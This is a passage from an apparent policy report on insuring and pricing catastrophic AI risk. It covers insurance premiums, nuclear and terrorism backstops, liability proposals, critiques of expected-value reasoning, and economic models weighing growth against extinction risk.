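Even when a policy covers a disaster, its price may be a poor guide to how likely the disaster is. The table uses the $100 billion disaster from the first section and an insurer that will pay at most $50 million of it. It assumes that the insurer keeps enough capital to pay the full limit, at a cost of 8% a year.

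| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss to society | Insurer's expected payout | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $5,000 | $4.00 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $50,000 | $4.05 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $500,000 | $4.46 million |

The disaster becomes a hundred times more likely from the top row to the bottom, but the premium rises by only about 11%, because nearly all of the premium pays for capital. An insurer that could share its capital among many unrelated risks would charge less, and its price would depend more on the disaster's probability, though it would still reflect only the first $50 million of the loss.

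Premiums are more informative about ordinary failures than about rare, severe ones. If an insurer has tested two banks' AI agents and charges one bank twice as much for the same cover and usage, it probably expects that bank's agent to make more mistakes or costlier ones. A refusal to insure is harder to interpret, because the insurer may think a disaster is likely, not know how likely one is, or already cover too many companies that use the same model.

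A company that uses its insurance premium as the cost of failure in a cost-benefit analysis can therefore leave out almost all of the tail risk. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the company, its victims and the government bear $99.95 million of the expected yearly loss.

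## Who pays for losses too large to insure?

Under limited liability, shareholders of a failed company can lose what they invested, but the company's victims normally have no claim on the shareholders' houses or savings. This limits how much money is available to compensate victims of a disaster. Suppose the firm that deploys the example system is worth $10 billion. If the system causes the $100 billion disaster, the firm can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, and victims and taxpayers bear at least $90 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 per year, its expected yearly cost is $10 million to society but only $1 million to the firm.

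The table assumes that the firm collects the whole $45 million a year that the system is otherwise worth.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Net benefit to society | Net benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $35 million | $44 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$55 million | $35 million |
| 1 in 100 | −$955 million | −$55 million |

Society should stop the deployment once the chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 2,200, but the firm has no financial reason to stop until it exceeds about 1 in 220. The firm also has too little reason to buy safeguards. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the $20 million safeguards would halve the risk and prevent $50 million of expected harm, but they would reduce the firm's own expected losses by only $5 million.

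Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would fail if they suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Several startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors being willing to put in more money. Trout still doubted that bankruptcy was the main problem, guessing that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash for accidents. Although this is a guess about two people, a company racing for customers may well be careless even when it can pay for the damage.

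### Three layers for nuclear accidents

The United States faced this problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover and barred claims against reactor owners above the combined $560 million.

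The act now has three layers. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the last column applies them to a $100 billion accident at one reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Share of a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $166 million per reactor | $15.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
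| Third | Whoever Congress chooses | Not set | $83.7 billion |

Reactor owners pay into the second layer of coverage only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. For the third layer, Congress has promised only to consider further relief, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

The scheme made private cover possible and kept it cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover. That is 0.22% of the limit, compared with about 9% for the single large risk in the previous section. The rate can be this much lower because insurers share each plant through a pool. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated in *Design,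 Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* that the worst single accident would have cost American insurers about 4% of one year's profits, so they needed little extra capital.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the pool gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exceeded the first layer of coverage. But as Trout points out, the private limit has grown little since 1957, after adjusting for inflation, so decades of experience have not persuaded insurers to take on the largest losses.

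The second layer gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's own inspection body once got two senior executives fired by taking its ignored warnings to their company's board and the regulator.

### How well did nuclear insurers judge the odds?

In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, Wood infers probabilities from insurers' premiums. In 1973 insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover above the first $40 million. About 58% of premiums was available for claims, so insurers would break even if they expected to pay $580 a year per million. That implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,700 per reactor that they would have to pay out this cover.

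Smaller accidents had higher implied odds. For an accident that caused $25 million in claims, as Three Mile Island did by Wood's count, the insurers' prices implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor per year, while the government's Reactor Safety Study implied 1 in 33,000. Three Mile Island happened after American reactors had run for a combined total of about 500 years. The chance of such an accident by then was about 1.5% using the government's figure and about 38% using the insurers'.

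One accident casts serious doubt on the government's estimate, but it doesn't show that the insurers were right. They sold no cover above $95 million, so we can't infer from their prices how likely they thought an accident costing billions was. They may also have charged more than their expected losses as compensation for taking the risk, in which case they expected accidents less often than these figures imply.

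The 1-in-400 estimate in the previous section is weaker evidence of insurers' foresight than it looks. Chernick and colleagues based it on premiums for 1981, when insurers already knew about the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are, which is unknown. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, the $83.7 billion that nobody has agreed to pay has an expected cost of about $840,000 a year, not far below the premium for the first layer. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected cost is about $84,000 a year. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan showed that such accidents are possible. It caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Japanese government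 had to step in.

Supporters answer that victims get money quickly and reliably. Trout adds that bankruptcy caps liability anyway, so a cap set well above a company's assets and backed by compulsory insurance is an improvement. This is true for victims, who could collect at most $10 billion from an uninsured company with $10 billion in assets but up to $16.3 billion under the nuclear scheme.

The benefit for safety is less clear. The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more into the second layer than any other owner, so its liability for public damage is limited to about $166 million for each of its reactors, when it could otherwise lose everything it has. The owner still has reason to be careful, because it would lose the reactor and inspectors watch it closely, but legal liability adds much less incentive. The government's own fees for nuclear cover did not encourage safety either. The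 government based them on a plant's maximum power output (Trout, 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*), so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

### Terrorism cover after 11 September

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised its price steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues report that construction projects stopped because developers could no longer meet the insurance conditions on their bank loans. The researchers fear similar disruption after a large AI failure, because so much AI risk is in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it.

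Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, customers may decline it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack. The programme has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026), but it has clearly affected the market. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect at once, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Crapo).

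The programme runs until December 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend it by seven years (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill.

The imaginary car bomb in Atlanta from the first section comes from a loss estimate that the programme requires of insurers every year. The instructions, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, specify 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind that carries the dust about 10 kilometres north-east. Each insurer must find its policies in that area and estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs. The exercise can show that one insurer covers half the buildings on a street, which a record of past attacks would not show.

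AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends the same exercise for AI. A regulator might ask every insurer what it would owe if a named model gave corrupted answers for a day. Insurers could answer without estimating how likely the failure is, but many would first have to find out which of their customers use the model.

The terrorism programme is a weaker model than Price-Anderson for paying for losses. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) adds that Congress designed the programme to reverse insurers' exclusion of terrorism, and that cover for cyberattacks needs a different structure. AI may need both a way to reverse exclusions and a different structure, since insurers have started to exclude AI and the largest losses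 would exceed their capacity even if they covered it.

### Proposals for AI

Most proposals for AI borrow from these two schemes. They differ in who has to estimate the tail risk and in why a developer would still try to reduce it.

| Proposal | Who estimates the tail risk | Why a developer would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer in advance, courts afterwards | It pays for the harm, up to a cap or its assets |
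| Mandatory cover | Insurers | Safer developers get lower premiums |
| Developers' mutual | The mutual's members and staff | Members pay for one another's disasters |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Safer developers pay less interest |
| Government backstop | An agency, or experts it consults | Safer developers pay lower fees, if fees follow risk |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Judges and juries | Near misses become expensive |

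Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless. Trout would apply it to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, let victims sue only the developer, and cap the developer's liability. He argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But doing less is the right response when a system's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Lawyers may also fight over what counts as an "AI incident", which is harder to recognise than a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this difficulty with copying nuclear insurance.

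The EU considered strict liability for AI in 2022, but the European Commission preferred a milder rule that would make it easier for victims to prove their case. The Commission's internal reviewers complained that it had not properly analysed an insurance option. The Commission estimated that the milder rule would raise liability premiums by €5 million to €16 million a year, but it had no figure for the extra compensation victims would receive because most of the products were not yet on sale. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

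Strict liability alone does nothing about bankruptcy, so Trout would also require the leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes. Suppose the $10 billion firm has to buy $20 billion of cover, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the firm pays $20 million a year and expects to lose another $10 million a year of its own assets. That still leaves it an expected profit of $15 million a year from a system that costs society $55 million.

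A realistic premium might have the opposite effect. If the insurer had to keep the full $20 billion available at a cost of 8% a year, it would charge at least $1.6 billion a year, and the firm could not afford to deploy the system even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000. So compulsory cover can be too weak to prevent a bad deployment, and it can also be so expensive that it prevents a good one.

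A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could avoid most of that cost by collecting money after a disaster, as reactor owners do. Trout and colleagues favour one for frontier developers, partly because members could pay jointly for safety research that none would fund alone. But far fewer members would share the bill. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, while five developers would have to pay $3 billion each, perhaps just after a disaster had sharply reduced the value of every AI company. Members would also have to let competitors' representatives inspect their most secret work.

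Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the industry. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and earn high interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Because the trust already holds the cash, nobody's bankruptcy can stop the payment. The interest rate would also give outsiders a market estimate of the risk, although investors know far less than the developers and would demand higher interest to compensate. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

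### Charging for the risk in advance

A government backstop can cover losses that no private scheme could. Trout and colleagues suggest one for AI, with layers like Price-Anderson's, and the government could require security measures from developers in return. To avoid repeating the flat nuclear fees, Trout proposes charging developers for each large training run according to its estimated risk. In the example, the fee for covering the full $100 billion would be $10 million a year if the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, which the firm could afford. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $100 million, which would make the firm stop.

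To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The method pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to put the risk above 1 in 1,000 and 30% do, everyone who chose that answer earns more. In theory, honest answers then earn the most as long as most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout would have independent experts outnumber them and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Even honest experts can misjudge the risk by a factor of ten, and the fee would then be wrong by the same factor.

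Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with larger public grants for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If two developers give $1 million each, the project receives $4 million, half of it public money, while a project with a single $2 million contribution receives no public money.

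Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would use the courts instead. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every $100 billion disaster. Charging the developer $1 billion for each near miss would cover the full expected cost of the disaster in amounts that a $10 billion firm can afford. If there were only five near misses per disaster, the charge for each would have to be $20 billion, and bankruptcy would again protect the firm from paying in full.

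Trout objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional, that suitable near misses may be rare, and that juries would guess at the probabilities. Developers might also find good lawyers a better investment than safety, though that objection applies to any kind of liability. The objection about juries is serious because specialists have failed for years to agree on these probabilities, and a jury would have only a few weeks to estimate them. The proposal also does nothing if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

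### When nobody is left to pay

Some disasters would cost more than any of these schemes could pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States were over $10 trillion, about nine times the capital that American property and liability insurers hold to cover claims of every kind. A government could borrow or raise taxes after an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale, but most of the people paying would be those the pandemic had harmed.

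Compensation would be impossible after human extinction or a collapse that destroyed courts, banks and governments. Catastrophe-bond money held in trust would be worthless, and no victim could sue. Trout accepts that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no additional reason to avoid such a catastrophe, because the developer's owners would lose everything anyway.

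Fees and near-miss damages could still influence developers, because developers would pay them before any extinction, when someone could still collect the money. They would work as a tax on dangerous projects, not as insurance. To set the tax, someone would have to choose a probability of extinction and a value for what extinction would destroy.

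## When does expected-value reasoning break down?

Any tax on extinction risk would be based on an expected value, but some economists and philosophers argue that expected-value reasoning breaks down for the worst disasters. They may mean that the expected value does not exist because the total grows without limit as the analyst adds worse outcomes, that it exists but nobody knows it, or that people should not act on it even if they know it. These problems are easy to confuse but need different remedies. For example, more data might reveal an unknown expected value but may not make an infinite one finite.

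### An expected loss with no limit

The best-known argument that an expected value may not exist is the "dismal theorem" in climate economics, which Weitzman named in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns how much people should give up today to provide one more unit of consumption in a distant future that might be much poorer.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Under constant relative risk aversion, a standard version of this assumption, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is today, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η measures how much people dislike risk. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η. At that value, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much as today if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

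Let Y be the growth in consumption, measured as the natural logarithm of C, so that a negative Y means people have become poorer. Suppose Y follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If η is 2, and leaving out any discount for impatience, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is

E[C^(−2)] = E[e^(−2Y)] = e^(2s²)

This is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, and about 66 million when s is 3. It is always finite if the analyst knows s.

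In practice, the analyst must estimate s from a limited number of past observations. These can make a very large s improbable but cannot rule it out. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a large s shrinks as a power of s, such as 1/s^10, and each new observation raises the power by one. But e^(2s²) eventually outgrows any power of s, so its average over all possible values of s is infinite, however many observations the analyst has.

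The forecast for Y leads to the same result. Averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. If the tail shrinks with the tenth power of distance from the center, a fall of 20 in Y is about a thousand times less likely than a fall of 10, but it makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable.

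Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income for even a small reduction in the risk, which Weitzman did not recommend. An infinite expected loss also cannot be used to compare policies, because it stays infinite even if a rule halves the chance of disaster.

### Where the infinity comes from

If Y fell by 20, someone who now consumes $50,000 a year would be left with about a hundredth of a cent a year. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity comes from outcomes that could never happen. They enter the total because the formula puts no limit on the value of an extra dollar of consumption as consumption approaches zero.

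Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the problem using the example of a killer asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's formula, people should pay to deflect it even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them is extremely expensive.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If the probability of ending up near consumption C shrinks in proportion to C^1.5 as C approaches zero, that expected value is finite when η is 2 but infinite when η is 3.

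Nordhaus looks at whether the best policy stops changing as planners consider rarer events. A building code designed for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep houses 100 metres from a fault. If rarer earthquakes barely change that distance, planners can stop considering them. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. The best policy can converge even when the expected loss does not. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they don't affect which policy is best.

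Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by at most about 12°C, which removes the infinite expected loss for climate change. He also studied economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. The tail did not look fat enough for the theorem to apply. This second argument is weaker, because a collapsing country can rely on trade and aid from its neighbours, which would not be available if the whole world collapsed. Advanced AI has no historical record comparable to the ice cores that could be used to set such a limit.

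### A finite answer that depends on the cap

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) avoids the infinity by assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond some level of warming. His thin-tailed and fat-tailed forecasts both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed forecast and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. The table uses his formulas, with η at 2, to show how much an extra unit would be worth on average compared with today.

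| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending on prevention because it puts more probability on moderate warming. A fat tail therefore does not always justify a stricter policy. Pindyck adds that a significant chance of a catastrophe that people can affordably prevent is enough to justify a strict policy, even without a fat tail.

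The table also supports Weitzman's earlier point that a cap replaces an infinite answer with one that depends on the cap. Under the fat-tailed forecast, raising the cap from 10°C to 100°C makes the answer about five times as large, although nobody has experienced such temperatures. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind the theorem than to its details.

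Weitzman's own cap is a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from a parameter, λ, that resembles the value of a statistical life but stands for the survival of civilisation. For one person's life, λ is roughly 100 times yearly consumption. If the chance of catastrophe is q and η is 2, his equations imply that society should be willing to give up this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

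qλ / (1 + qλ)

| λ, in multiples of consumption | Share to remove a 1-in-200 risk | Share to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for civilisation than for one person, but wage studies cannot show whether it is 1,000 or 10,000. The economist Antony Millner shows that even when each individual's possible loss is limited, some ways of combining people's welfare make society treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad.

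Society can't spend a large share of its income on preventing every catastrophe it faces. Pindyck points out that if people would pay 10% of national income to avoid each of 12 catastrophes, the total would be 120%. The right amount to spend on AI risk therefore depends partly on the cost of preventing other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism.

Analysts can also impose a cap by accident. If a computer runs a risk model 10,000 times, a 1-in-100,000 disaster has a 90% chance of never appearing in the results. Weitzman warns that simulations of climate change can miss the worst outcomes in this way, and the same applies to simulations of AI misuse.

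### When nobody knows the odds

Even when an expected value is finite, it may be unknown. Economists often call this deep uncertainty "Knightian", after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. The objection to using expected value here is that an official who multiplies by a probability without any basis for it makes a guess look like a measurement. Phillips-Robins cites the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who believe people can discuss catastrophes such as "our subjection to robots" only through stories.

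The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of precautionary rules but makes an exception for catastrophes. As Farber describes it, the mildest version of Sunstein's principle requires only that regulators take very unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stronger version, regulators pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and under the strongest, they try to eliminate the worst case. Sunstein has since supported maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, for some catastrophic risks.

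Farber finds that regulators most often face deep uncertainty about catastrophes that have no precedent, such as runaway AI, or that are extremely rare, such as pandemics caused by new viruses. By contrast, a regulator can find out how often chatbots misquote prices by testing the chatbots.

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think an attack that day is very unlikely, even if they refuse to give a number.

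A related argument, called the Dutch book, uses bets to show that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. Suppose an official pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI model causes a disaster, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it does not. The official has spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever happens. According to the argument, people need to assign probabilities that add up to one to avoid such losses.

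But the official can avoid a certain loss without choosing a single probability. One way is to pay at most 20 cents for the disaster ticket and at most 50 cents for the other. Those limits are consistent with any probability of disaster from 20% to 50%.

Officials can't avoid making a decision the way they can decline a bet, so Phillips-Robins's point that every decision implies a probability still stands. But the implied probability can be very vague. For example, rejecting the $20 million safety rule from the first section is consistent with a yearly chance of disaster of either 1 in 3,000 or zero. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, doubts that anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

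### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Other critics object to acting on an expected value even when the odds are known. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends a trillion years of happy life. The expected gain is 1,000 years each, yet drinking the potion seems crazy. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a large enough prize justifies such a gamble, however unlikely the prize is.

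A government could face a similar choice between an air pollution programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives and equally expensive research that has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction. The research would save 8 lives on average if the government counts only the 8 billion people alive today, but about 10 million if it also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future.

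*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a story in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal hardly believes the promise, but he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and so on without limit, so the mugger can offset any fixed doubt by promising more. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, and the argument relies only on the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect humanity's long-term future.

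One reply is that we should find bigger promises less credible. If a promise ten times as large is a hundred times less credible, its expected value falls to a tenth. Phillips-Robins notes that credibility falls this way in some models of how people should learn from evidence. However, the reply works only if credibility falls faster than the stakes rise, which is not guaranteed.

A simpler solution is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, as zero. Phillips-Robins reports that some agencies already use thresholds, and that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

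If analysts ignore risks below a probability threshold, their result can depend on how a decision is divided up. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and releasing an AI system carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the developer splits the release into 100 stages with a 1-in-10-million chance each, every stage falls below the threshold, and the analysis leaves out the whole risk even though the total danger has not changed. Analysts could apply the threshold to the combined risk instead, but they would have to decide which releases and which developers to combine.

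Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can make tiny differences in probability decisive. If the threshold is 1 in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion counts as an expected loss of $101 million, while a 0.99-in-a-million chance of the same loss counts as zero.

Phillips-Robins describes a related argument. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives seems better than the certainty of saving one. It also seems worth accepting a slightly lower chance to save vastly more people, and then a slightly lower chance again. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.99999, the chance falls below 1 in a million after about 1.4 million steps. Anyone who agrees to every step ends up accepting that long shot. Avoiding this means naming a step at which an enormous gain stops being worth a minute extra risk, and using a threshold makes the choice of step arbitrary.

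*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism face problems of their own, such as having their choices depend on events in ancient Egypt. A cap on the total value of the world could have this effect. If the ancient Egyptians led very happy lives, the total would be closer to the cap, and saving someone today would count for less. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument of this kind against more recent objections.

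These inconsistencies are a good reason not to write a fixed threshold into law, but they do not make the potion attractive. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position in which people could leave some of these gambles unranked and be free to take the long shot or refuse it.

### Chatbots, cyberattacks and extinction

Expected-value reasoning works well for ordinary chatbot errors, such as when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a refund. The airline can count such mistakes, and each one costs at most a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Even if the chatbot made the same mistake with every customer, the total cost would be finite. Weitzman himself says that fat tails matter much less when a risk affects only a small part of what a person or a society has.

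A cyber disaster could cost far more, but the loss still has a limit, so its expected value exists. That value is hard to estimate because attack data quickly go out of date. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, and the damage between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $20 billion a year. Anywhere in that range, a measure that removes the risk is worth buying at $5 million a year but not at $50 billion. At $1 billion, the answer depends on odds that nobody knows. None of these probabilities is small enough to raise the problem of fanaticism.

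The expected loss from human extinction is infinite only if the analyst treats extinction as infinitely bad. Phillips-Robins considers that assumption implausible, partly because people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things they value. A finite value makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends heavily on which value the analyst chooses, as it does with λ.

The probability of extinction from AI is also unknown, and forecasts of it are unreliable. In 2009 Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen nightmare scenarios but considered climate change more worrying, a judgement he admitted might be "little more than raw intuition". He worried less about asteroids because astronomers can estimate the odds, and he worried less about genetically modified crops because evolution gives some reason to expect their genes would not spread in the wild.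 Neither reason applies to AI that is more capable than people, so by his criteria it is closer to climate change than to asteroids or modified crops.

Whether fanaticism is a problem depends on how much a decision changes the chance of extinction. If a pause in AI development would cut that chance from 2% to 1%, a government can support it without relying on tiny probabilities, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance. If one company's safety measure would cut the chance by only one in a billion, it would save an average of 8 of the 8 billion people alive today, and any case for spending billions of dollars on it would depend on counting people who do not yet exist.

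## What do economic models say about AI that could cause human extinction?

A government deciding whether to pause AI development has to weigh what people would lose by waiting against how much safer waiting would make them. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice and reached very different answers. In one model, society should never use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year if it also brings a 2% yearly risk of extinction. In another, launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) lengthens the average life even if it has a 96% chance of killing everyone.

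### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society chooses the number of years, T, to run it. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume c for ever. The best T makes this as large as possible:

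e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here u(c) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets each year from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1

The curvature parameter γ, which the previous section called η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and Jones sets it using the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million for someone with 40 years left to live, each year is worth $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

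If today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is 6. Under log utility (γ = 1), the utility of consumption c is 6 + log c, which can rise without limit. When γ is 2, it is 7 − 1/c, which never exceeds 7 however rich people get.

Using this AI for 40 years would make people 55 times richer, with a 67% chance of survival. Under log utility, wellbeing would rise from 6 to 10. Multiplying 10 by the chance of survival gives an expected wellbeing of 6.7, which is higher than 6, so using the AI would be worth the risk. When γ is 2, extra income adds less to wellbeing, which would rise only to 6.98. Expected wellbeing would then be 4.7, so people would be better off never using the AI than using it for 40 years. Running it for a few years would still be worthwhile, because the first gains in income add the most to wellbeing.

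| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk of extinction, δ, is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in every row is never to start using AI. The first year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a δ chance of losing a life worth six times consumption, so starting makes sense only if δ is below about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

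The cutoff is higher for poorer people, who have more to gain from growth. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version, Jones treats extinction as a single risk at launch and calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

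| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because utility has a ceiling. That ceiling applies to each year's utility, so living more years can still add to the total. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate brings the total discount rate to 2%. A constant yearly utility of u is then worth u/0.02, or 50u. Halving the death rate raises this to u/0.015, or about 67u. A 25% risk of extinction would reduce the expected value back to 50u, so halving the death rate would justify a risk of up to 25% even without economic growth.

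Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was the best choice under some assumptions.

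### How much to spend on safety

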